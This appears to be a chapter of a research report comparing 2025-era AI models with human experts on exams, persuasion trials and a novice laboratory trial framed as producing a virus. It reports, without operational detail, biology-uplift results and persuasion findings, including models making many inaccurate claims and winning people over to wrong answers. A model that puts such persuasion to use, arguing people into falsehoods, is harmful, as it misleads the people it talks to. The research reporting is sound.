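High scores on self-contained tasks did not necessarily mean that AI would speed up experienced programmers on large projects. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that the research organisation METR ran in early 2025. It recruited 16 developers with 246 real tasks from projects that they had worked on for five years on average and that averaged 1.1 million lines of code. A simulated coin flip decided whether a developer could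 use AI on each task, and those who used it mostly chose Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24 per cent, but tasks took 19 per cent longer with it (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). Afterwards they still believed that it had saved them 20 per cent. The trial measured people working with older models than those that won the contests, so it doesn't show how GPT-5 would have done on the same tasks alone. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) found that ten returning developers took 18 per cent less time with AI and 47 new ones took 4 per cent less, though both confidence intervals included no effect. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI.

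## Exam questions set against domain experts

Exams written by specialists cover many fields, unlike programming contests, which compare a model with the best people at one skill. The models of 2025 had their clearest lead over any individual in breadth. A single model could answer questions in both virology and solid-state physics at about the level of someone with a doctorate, while a virologist has no special advantage in solid-state physics.

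A model with broad expertise could bring power by replacing some of the specialists a plan would otherwise require. Someone who needs a chemist, an engineer and a lawyer has to find all three, pay them and trust them with part of the plan. How many of them a model can replace depends on how its answers compare with a specialist's, and the tests of 2025 gave conflicting results.

### Graduate-level science questions

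GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote them so that a web search would not be enough to find the answer. According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts who had or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field got 65 per cent right, or 74 per cent after discounting questions they later recognised as flawed. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34 per cent, although they spent over 30 minutes on average with unrestricted access to the web.

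Each question has four options, so guessing alone gives 25 per cent. If a candidate knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, the expected score is

s = k + (1 − k) / 4

A score of 34 per cent then corresponds to knowing 12 per cent of the answers, and a score of 65 per cent to knowing 53 per cent. The formula ignores partial knowledge, but it gives an idea of how little a good scientist's training helps outside their own field.

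Developers usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39 per cent when the benchmark came out. In August 2025, gpt-oss-120b, a free, downloadable model that was not among OpenAI's strongest, scored 80.1 per cent without tools, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

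The experts' 65 per cent covers all 448 questions, so it is not directly comparable with the 80 per cent on Diamond. A question entered Diamond only if both expert checkers answered it correctly, which gave them a perfect score on that subset. A new panel of specialists would score lower than that, though probably above 65 per cent. Diamond scores are therefore good evidence that models matched specialists in three sciences at once, but weaker evidence that they beat each specialist in his own field.

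GPQA is now saturated. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Text Only (Preview)* says a harder exam was built partly because frontier models had already reached or exceeded human level on GPQA. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, listed GPQA Diamond as a legacy evaluation on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

### An exam made of questions that models failed

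The harder exam, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, from nearly 1,000 contributors. One question is about how many tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, and another is about the syllables in a verse of a Hebrew psalm.

Contributors first tried each question on several frontier models. A short-answer question qualified only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one got it right. Of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 passed this filter and went to human reviewers. The low initial scores were therefore partly a result of the filter, as Phan and colleagues acknowledge.

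In early 2025 GPT-4o scored 2.7 per cent and OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0. By August gpt-oss-120b had reached 19.0 per cent with tools. Phan and colleagues had thought it plausible that a model would pass 50 per cent by the end of the year. That forecast was slightly too optimistic. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), the best score on 12 February 2026 was 48.4 per cent, by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think.

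The exam came without a human baseline. Live Science puts experts at around 90 per cent in their own fields, but this is hard to reconcile with the exam's own audit, in which experts disagreed with an estimated 15.4 per cent of the answers. At that rate of disagreement, they would score about 85 per cent at best. Gemini's 48.4 per cent was probably more than any one person would get, though presumably well below the score of a team with a specialist for every subject.

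### Biology and chemistry questions from the UK government

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, has proper human baselines. The Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, wrote two private sets of over 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. They cover experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of computational tools and general knowledge. Some involve troubleshooting, or working out why an experiment has failed. The results below include models released up to October 2025, which the Institute does not name.

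| Test | Experts' score | Best models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 38% | About 60% higher than experts |
| Chemistry questions | 48% | Above experts, by less than in biology |
| Biology troubleshooting | 44% | Almost 90% higher than experts |
| Chemistry troubleshooting | 38% | Above experts |
| Troubleshooting from images (three tasks) | 42%, 48% and 64% | Above experts for the first time in mid-2025 |

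The percentages in the last column are relative to the experts' scores. A score 60 per cent above the experts' 38 per cent is 38 × 1.6, or about 61 per cent. The best model therefore scored about 23 percentage points above the experts and 39 below full marks. The same calculation gives the best model a little over 80 per cent in biology troubleshooting.

In 2022 the best models scored about 40 per cent below the experts in biology, or roughly 23 per cent in absolute terms. The best models overtook the experts on the biology questions at the beginning of 2024 and on troubleshooting in the middle of that year. By late 2025 every frontier model the Institute tested was better than the experts at troubleshooting.

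The image questions imitate a novice asking for help with a photograph, such as one of bacterial colonies in a dish. Until shortly before mid-2025, models gave much worse advice than a doctoral student in a relevant laboratory would have. Their later success is surprising because GPT-5 scored zero for visual reasoning in the ten-ability test. Knowledge of what usually goes wrong may have made up for weak vision. Trials with people are needed to find out whether good answers help a novice in the laboratory.

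The experts in the comparison group had doctorates in relevant subjects or equivalent experience, such as four or more years in biosecurity policy. A policy specialist may know little about laboratory technique, and a biochemist may rarely use the software in question. Such gaps would help explain the experts' low scores. Part of the models' lead probably came from breadth again, this time within a single science.

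Justen (2025) found a similar pattern in an independent study, *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, which tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight benchmarks, with ten runs on each. The top score on the text-only part of a difficult virology test rose more than fourfold over the period, and o3 did twice as well as expert virologists. Several models also matched or exceeded experts on the biology questions in GPQA and on a test of planning DNA cloning.

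### Tests on which the scientists did better

In one test in OpenAI's August 2025 model card, however, the median expert scored higher than every model compared. OpenAI made the test, ProtocolQA Open-Ended, by removing the answer options from 108 multiple-choice questions about published laboratory procedures. Each question describes a procedure with a serious mistake in it and the result, and the candidate has to say how to fix it. The experts were 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience. Their median score was 42 per cent, and o3 came closest among the models.

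The card covers three similar tests, and the verdict changes from one to the next.

| Test | Format | Experts' score | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (350 questions) | Multiple choice | 40% (average) | All above |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple choice | 63% (80th percentile); 80% (consensus) | All above 63%, none above 80% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended (108 questions) | Short answer | 42% (median); 54% (consensus) | All below both |
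| TroubleshootingBench (156 questions) | Short answer | 36.4% (80th percentile) | All below |

How models compared with experts varied with the format of the questions. Models did better than at least some measure of expert performance on both multiple-choice tests and worse on both short-answer tests. A candidate who picks the fix for a failed experiment from a list only has to recognise it, and a wrong option may be easy to rule out. The short-answer version is closer to a scientist's work, because a scientist whose experiment has failed has no list.

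Question format does not fully explain the difference, because the UK AI Security Institute also used open-ended questions and found the models far ahead of experts. Its results include newer models than OpenAI's card, which came out just before GPT-5, but that is not the full explanation either, because the Institute had seen a model beat its experts at troubleshooting as early as mid-2024. TroubleshootingBench uses procedures that scientists had used themselves and that were not available online, so its results are consistent with Toner's point that models struggle with unwritten knowledge. However, the models also did worse than the experts on ProtocolQA, which used common published procedures. The remaining possible explanations are the difficulty of the questions, the strictness of the graders and the skill of the experts, but the published results are not enough to tell which of these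 mattered.

The choice of experts alone determines whether models beat them on the tacit-knowledge test. Models beat a scientist who does better than 80 per cent of her colleagues, but they did not beat the experts' consensus answers. The better comparison depends on whom the model would replace. A small group that could recruit at most one scientist gains something from a model at that level, whereas a state with a full research institute may gain very little.

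A poor grader can also reverse a result. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem in which a rope holds three balls together under the weight of a fourth. If each ball weighs P, the official answer for the tension in the rope is √6P/18. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, answered P/(3√6). Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 gives the official one, but the automatic grader compared the form of the expressions and gave no credit. The problem comes from the PHYBench benchmark, on which the model's score rose from 26.5 to 90.2 per cent after physicists removed 13 of the 100 questions and the team switched to a better grader.

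Language models do much of the grading elsewhere. They can match equivalent formulas, but they may also give credit to an answer that only sounds right. The Institute used them for its troubleshooting questions and says that checking their quality remains a significant part of its work.

### Faulty answer keys

Hard exams are especially likely to contain mistakes, because few people can check them. Reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam did not have to verify a full solution if it would take them more than five minutes. Phan and colleagues later found that experts disagreed with about 18 per cent of a sample of its questions in biology, chemistry and health. The figure rose to 25 per cent when one dissenting reviewer was enough to count a question as disputed.

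Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) were much stricter. In *HLE-Verified*, they confirmed only 668 of the 2,500 questions as they stood, revised 1,143 and classed the other 689 as uncertain. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the verified version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. The team, from the Chinese company Alibaba, used models' answers to help find suspicious questions and suggest repairs. Human experts made the final decisions, but using models' answers could still have tilted the new key slightly towards what models tend to answer.

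The correction was even larger in physics. Ansari and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the exam's physics questions rose from 47.3 to 78.7 per cent after specialists had reviewed them, but the number of questions fell from 202 to 116. The model earned the equivalent of about 96 correct answers on the original set and 91 on the smaller one, so nearly all of the gain came from removing questions it had failed. The auditors also examined only questions that the model had failed on every attempt, so a faulty question stayed in if any of the model's answers matched the answer key.

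A smaller benchmark in condensed matter theory provides better evidence. Ansari and colleagues kept 49 of its 50 questions, repaired 29 of them and used the same grader before and after. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0 to 87.2 per cent. The physicists say the repairs did not make the physics easier. If so, flaws in the questions caused roughly two thirds of the model's apparent failures on that benchmark.

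GPQA Diamond seems to have fewer errors in its answer key. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used a statistical search for suspicious answer keys and flagged 6 of 165 questions. On these, stronger models tended to choose the same option, which the key marked wrong. The key could be mistaken, but the question writers had also designed the wrong options to be tempting, so the models probably chose a wrong answer on some of the six.

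Errors of this kind limit how high models can score. Justen found that models levelled off well below 100 per cent on several older biology tests, and suspected faulty data. A model that scores 80 per cent on an exam with many wrong answer keys may have little room left to improve. Artificial Analysis now lists the original Humanity's Last Exam as a legacy evaluation too, and its current index includes a set called HLE-Diamond.

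### Confident wrong answers

An expert who doesn't know something can usually say so. Most exams give no credit for that, but a guess is sometimes right, so a model that always guesses scores higher than an equally knowledgeable one that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure.

Phan and colleagues had each model state its confidence from 0 to 100 per cent along with its answer. They measured the gap between confidence and accuracy with the root-mean-square calibration error. The calculation sorts answers into groups by stated confidence and combines the gaps:

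error = √( Σ (nᵢ / N) × (accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ)² )

Here nᵢ is the number of answers in group i and N is the total. GPT-4o had an error of 89 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest of the eight models tested, at 73 per cent. Since GPT-4o got only 2.7 per cent of the questions right, its stated confidence must typically have been around 90 per cent.

The way the exam was built exaggerates this overconfidence. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated, answering 90 of 100 questions correctly and stating 90 per cent confidence on each. If an examiner keeps only the ten it got wrong, the model will look badly overconfident. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues separately that calibration error does not measure how often a model invents answers, since a model that was always wrong but always reported zero confidence would have a perfect calibration score.

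AA-Omniscience tests the behaviour more directly. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, gave models 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models had no search tools, and their instructions were to answer only if confident. The main score is

index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

A wrong answer therefore lowers the score by as much as a right one raises it, and admitting ignorance leaves it unchanged. A separate hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not get fully right. The table shows results from the launch in November 2025. The number of wrong answers and three of the four index values were calculated from the published rates.

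| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 49% | 31 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39 | About 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 26% | 22 | About −6 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 39% | 81% | 49 | About −10 |

GPT-5 answered more than twice as many questions correctly as the small Claude Haiku 4.5 but scored lower, because wrong answers lost points and it seldom declined to answer. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a program that refused every question would have placed fourth. Models from three laboratories led in the six subject areas, so no one model was the best source in every field.

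The test has no human baseline. Its makers filtered the questions to be hard for current models, so it doesn't measure how often a model would mislead someone with everyday questions. Models also take the test without the search engine that most users would give them. Artificial Analysis has since moved to a revised version, and newer models may behave differently, but models still made errors on easy questions in 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found that the top five models answered 96 to 98 per cent of elementary questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to be right every time across repeats and close variants.

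Confident errors do the most harm to the people who would gain most from a model's breadth. A chemist can often spot a wrong answer about chemistry and ask again, but someone who uses a model because he has no chemist cannot. If his plan depends on ten such answers, each 90 per cent likely to be right and independent of the others, all ten will be right only about 35 per cent of the time. He can improve those odds where answers are easy to check, as with contest programs. In a laboratory, however, a wrong answer may leave no clue about which step failed, so he may still need the expert.

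## Randomised trials of persuasion and of laboratory help

An exam score measures the quality of a model's answers, but people may ignore a good answer, misunderstand it or be unable to act on it. To learn how a model affects people, researchers have to compare people who used it with people who didn't. This comparison can mislead if people choose whether to use the model, because those who do may be keener or more skilled to begin with. Assigning the model at random avoids this problem by making the two groups alike on average in everything else, so a difference in results larger than chance would produce must come from the model.

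The effect is a simple subtraction:

effect = average result with the model − average result in the comparison group

The size of the effect depends on what the comparison group gets, which may be a conversation with a person, internet access or nothing. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it. The earlier trials with consultants and programmers measured it in office work and coding.

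Persuasion and laboratory skill matter more directly for power. A system that can change people's minds could win votes, money and helpers, and one that can guide novices through laboratory work could help them do dangerous biology. Researchers have run large trials of both, and the models did far better at persuasion.

### Debates and quizzes against human rivals

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 participants each hold a short debate with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents, both human and AI, received basic information about the participant's background. GPT-4 with this information was more persuasive than human opponents in 64.4 per cent of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Those odds are about 81 per cent better than even, with a confidence interval of 26 to 161 per cent.

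Many people feared that AI systems would persuade by tailoring arguments to each listener, but the experiment supported this fear less strongly than it first appeared to. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported an error in one calculation (*Author Correction*, 2026). After the correction, GPT-4's odds of persuading were 49 per cent higher with the personal information than without it, but the interval ran from −3 to 128 per cent, so the difference could be due to chance. GPT-4's advantage over human opponents remained.

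People who argue without any reward may not try very hard, which would make a model look more persuasive by comparison. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) therefore paid both the human persuaders and the people they tried to persuade. Of the 1,242 participants, 888 took a quiz with ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some took it alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. Human persuaders earned money whenever a quiz taker chose the answer they argued for.

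| Persuader | Correct answers when it argued for the right answer | Correct answers when it argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Paid people | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Quiz takers chose a given answer 67.5 per cent of the time when Claude argued for it and 59.9 per cent of the time when paid human persuaders did. Claude's advantage was largest when it argued for a wrong answer. It lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points, almost twice as much as the human persuaders did.

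Claude's lead over the human persuaders shrank during the quiz from about 13 points to roughly 4, falling by about one point with each question. Most of the decline came on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had confidently rejected one of its wrong answers, they followed its advice 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 72.6 per cent otherwise. They did not become more suspicious of human persuaders in the same way. This suggests that people can learn to distrust a model, at least if they know enough to spot its errors.

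The result also depended on the model. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, Liu and colleagues found no significant overall difference between the model and the paid human persuaders, although the model was still better at arguing for wrong answers. This comparison is weaker because it reused the human persuaders from the earlier experiment and so did not randomly assign participants to a person or to DeepSeek.

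### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, run between December 2024 and May 2025, in which 76,977 UK adults discussed one or more of 707 political issues with a model. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A control group had no persuasive conversation. On average across models and sets of instructions, opinions moved by 9.4 points on this scale.

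GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive, and GPT-4.5 52 per cent more, when the model talked with people than when they read a 200-word message it had written.

The researchers then varied the models and their instructions to see what increased the effect.

| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Tailoring arguments to the person | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
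| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies with a program trained to predict persuasion (two open models) | 2.32 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, presumably of the same size | 3.50 |

Personalisation helped only slightly. Giving models a participant's opinions and reasons, training them on personal data, and using such data to select replies each added at most one point. The experiments were far larger than the GPT-4 debates, so they are better evidence of how much personalisation helps.

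Changes to a model after its main training had larger effects. The program in the fourth row, called a reward model, was trained on more than 56,000 conversations to identify which replies tended to change minds. At every turn, the language model wrote at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the most promising. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the level of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The same method added only about 0.6 points for models that large companies had already trained extensively. An actor without a frontier model could therefore get much of the persuasive benefit of having one.

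The methods that worked best generally led models to make more factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues counted about 467,000 claims in over 91,000 conversations, and found that each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Asking models to supply information worked better than asking them to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. Some of the psychological strategies did worse than just telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

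More claims also meant more errors. Automated checks, which the team compared with the work of professional fact-checkers, rated 81 per cent of all claims accurate. The share fell when the instructions called for facts and evidence, from 78 per cent under other instructions to 62 per cent for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, and from 70 to 56 per cent for GPT-4.5 in one of the experiments. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would have moved opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, with about 30 per cent of its claims inaccurate.

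The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to invent information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of producing many claims quickly. This is mildly reassuring because honest campaigners could check the facts without losing much persuasive power, though dishonest ones would have little reason to do so.

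### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

Most people are not trained to persuade, so beating them is weak evidence that a model could replace a skilled campaigner. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, that pitted models against much stronger human persuaders. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but also later ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so the results don't describe only the models of 2025.

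The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten policy issues for the contest, researched them for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, plus a bonus based on how persuasive they were compared with AI. The researchers also held a three-week tournament among 1,154 ordinary people to find the most persuasive, and hired 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. In each experiment, the researchers randomly assigned participants to chat by text with a person, a persuasive model or a model that discussed something unrelated to politics, and did not tell them which.

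| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament's best performers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The lead over the coached debaters comes from a separate comparison with the AI results in their own study. By the same method, AI's lead over the debaters before coaching was 6.0 points. No individual human persuader had an estimated effect as large as AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed the persuader's position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to people, depending on the persuaders' group.

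During the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and saw how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's opinion. They could also look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made about 54 per cent more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could have been due to chance.

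Limiting the AI's message length and speed had a much clearer effect. The debaters took 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the models wrote about 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers held the models to roughly human length and speed, the estimated difference between the models and the coached debaters was zero, with an interval of −1.7 to +1.6 points. The number of factual claims per conversation dropped from about 37 to about 12.

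At human speed, the models matched some of the best debaters in the world, and their lead came from writing much more in the same time. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it doesn't show which mattered more. It also doesn't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people. Across 13 groups of people and models, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasion, but the number of claims was not randomly assigned, and a long reply full of claims may also give an impression of expertise. Confident wording is not a good general explanation. Liu and colleagues had suggested that Claude's advantage in the quiz came partly from extreme words such as "completely" and "totally", but in the 2026 experiments the models used fewer such words than people did.

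Participants were also poor judges of accuracy. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had lied. False claims were associated with as much persuasion as true ones, so a debater or a model would not have lost much by making things up.

The last experiment measured donations of real money, because people can change a survey answer without giving anything up. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 competed against 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with an unrelated conversation, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (interval 11.3 to 18.1).

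These were good fundraisers working in an unfamiliar setting. They had to type each message from scratch, because the software blocked copying and pasting, and they could not be seen or heard or use a prepared leaflet. Donating part of an unexpected pound is also easier than agreeing to a monthly payment. The result is strong evidence that a model can raise small sums in a text chat, but weaker evidence about doorstep fundraising.

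### Whether the effects would matter outside a study

Models did less well in earlier studies. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2023 meta-analysis (a statistical combination of earlier results) by Huang and Wang, in which AI was no more persuasive than people on average. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* compared later results by type of model and found no significant difference between the GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3 families. It would probably have found one if newer models were much more persuasive.

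But that comparison had only three to five results per family, from studies with different topics and designs, so it could easily have missed a moderate improvement. Its newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 3.5-point gap between two versions of GPT-4o is more informative because the same experiment tested both. The older results are a good reason not to assume that every model persuades better than people in every setting, but they don't invalidate the results of direct contests with strong opponents.

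A more serious problem is that the effects fade. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, participants in the debating contests were contacted again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

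About a seventh of AI's effect on opinions therefore remained. A lasting change of nearly two points after one conversation of about 14 minutes is still notable, and makes it less likely that participants were only telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. The points are on a scale of agreement and don't translate into two per cent of the vote, since a person can move from 60 to 62 and vote as before. Fading matters less to a fraudster or a fundraiser, who needs someone to agree only once, than to a political movement, which needs people to stay convinced.

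Repeated conversations might restore the effect or build on it, but none of these trials tested that over months. The quiz gives some reason for doubt, since people followed Claude less as the questions went on. But Claude argued for many wrong answers in the quiz, and people could catch some of them. A campaigner who made only claims that listeners cannot check might keep their trust longer.

Participants also had good reasons to pay attention. They had signed up for a study, and in the 2026 experiments they earned about £12 an hour. In the 2025 experiments they could leave after two exchanges and keep their fee, yet conversations averaged seven exchanges, so many seem to have been interested. But people who volunteer for research are probably more willing than most to discuss housing policy.

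Reaching people who have not volunteered may be the largest obstacle. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that long, attentive conversations are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey, citing work by Chen and others on the risks chatbots pose to democracies. They add that messages tend to differ much more in how many people see them than in how well they persuade. A politician with a mediocre message and a large television audience may change more minds than a more persuasive chatbot that few people use. Websites and messaging services can also demand proof of identity, which makes it harder to approach strangers in large numbers.

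One answer is that people already go to chatbots on their own. The UK AI Security Institute surveyed nearly 2,500 British voters and found that 32 per cent of chatbot users had asked about election topics in the week before the 2024 general election, equivalent to about 13 per cent of eligible voters. The company that runs a chatbot is much better placed to benefit from this than an outside campaigner, who gains nothing unless he can influence what the chatbot argues.

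In the Institute's own randomised trials, ordinary use of a chatbot to learn about political issues increased belief in true statements and reduced belief in false ones by almost exactly as much as searching the internet did. The Institute acknowledges that other studies have found less favourable results. In the large experiments, the persuasive models had been instructed to persuade, so a chatbot's influence depends a good deal on who writes its instructions.

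The experiments were also limited to text between strangers. A voter may trust her brother or doctor more than a chatbot that gives her 37 facts, and a negotiator can offer something in return for agreement. Telling people that they are talking to AI may not do much to protect them from being persuaded, since earlier research cited by the 2026 team found that such labels did not make messages less persuasive.

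### Novices in a laboratory

Models of 2025 also did well on written biology questions, often better than specialists. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this knowledge would help beginners do practical work, in a trial with 153 people between late June and late August 2025. Most were undergraduates, and half had studied a biological subject, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques.

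Random assignment gave 77 of them access to frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 the internet alone. The companies' filters for dangerous biology were switched off. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were in. They then had 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on five tasks that together stood in for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

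The main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Before the trial, the researchers assumed that models would roughly double this share, and specialists and experienced forecasters predicted something similar in a survey.

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Outside forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% |
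| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The percentages in the last row represent five people with the internet alone and four with models. The rate with models was 0.79 times the rate with the internet alone, but the confidence interval for this ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models greatly reducing the chance of success, having no effect on it or more than doubling it.

With numbers this small, chance can strongly affect the result. If models truly doubled the chance of success from 6.6 per cent to 13.2, about ten people with models and five without would finish on average. That difference of five would vary from trial to trial with a standard deviation of nearly four, so many trials of this size would fail to establish that models had helped. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It could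 rule out a very large effect with more confidence than a moderate one.

The separate tasks are more informative, because more people completed at least one of them. The clearest case was growing cells, where about 69 per cent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without. People with models also succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. It was significant among people who attended nearly all sessions, but that comparison is less reliable because attendance may depend on how well someone is doing.

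After the trial, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. It estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and that there was about an 86 per cent probability that access helped at all. People with access also got further on average, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Together these analyses make a modest benefit more likely than none, but they deserve less weight than the main result because the team chose them after seeing how few people finished.

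Between the second week and the eighth, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, which makes sense because manual skills are easier to copy from a video than from text. Manual skill was not the only difficulty, because the models also made frequent mistakes on one task that required analysing genetic sequences.

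People may also have used the models poorly. About 40 per cent of those with access never uploaded a picture, even though by mid-2025 the best models could give good advice about photographs in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. However, people who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells. By contrast, the Institute reports that in its own laboratory studies, novices succeeded at hard tasks with a model's help and those who interacted with it more did better, but it has published no success rates. Heavier use may not be why they did better, because keen participants would probably both ask more questions and work harder.

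The Institute found a much larger effect when the product was a written plan. Non-experts with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for a virology procedure, compared with a group using only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). Their success rate was less than 4.7 times as high, by an amount that depends on the internet group's rate. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, about 54 per cent of the group with models would have. If 50 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, about 82 per cent of the group with models would have.

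Both findings date from 2025. In the laboratory trial, GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 only for the last week. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as the most that models could do, since later systems are better at biological data and people are learning to use them. The trial also left out the work of setting up a laboratory and obtaining materials, which a person acting alone would have to do.

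### Why persuasion carried over to people and laboratory help mostly did not

In persuasion, a model's text is the finished product, since it can change a reader's mind by itself. In the laboratory, a novice still has to select the model's advice, understand it and carry it out by hand, often over several days. The Institute's protocol result fits this difference, because the finished product there was also a text.

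Laboratory work also requires several successes in a row. People with models were 1.25 times as likely to succeed at growing cells. If that had raised the completion rate for the core tasks by the same proportion, and models had made no difference to the other two core tasks, the rate would have risen from 6.6 to about 8.2 per cent, or roughly one extra success among 77 people.

Mistakes also do more damage in an experiment than in an argument. A false statistic in a conversation about tax policy usually doesn't weaken the argument, since listeners rarely notice it, but a wrong instruction in an experiment can ruin a week's work whether or not anyone notices. Models outdid the debaters by producing many claims quickly, which is of little use to a novice who can't tell which claims are right.

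The design of the trials explains part of the contrast. The persuasion experiments mostly measured opinions within minutes and used a comparison group that nobody had tried to persuade. The laboratory trial measured success over eight weeks, and its comparison group had textbooks, search engines and instructional videos. If the persuasion experiments had counted only changes of opinion that lasted most of a year, their effects would have looked modest too.

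The laboratory result also applies only to novices. A small group with one trained biologist would not face the obstacles that stopped most of the novices, and this trial cannot show how much a model would help such a group.

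## Long tasks and repeated runs

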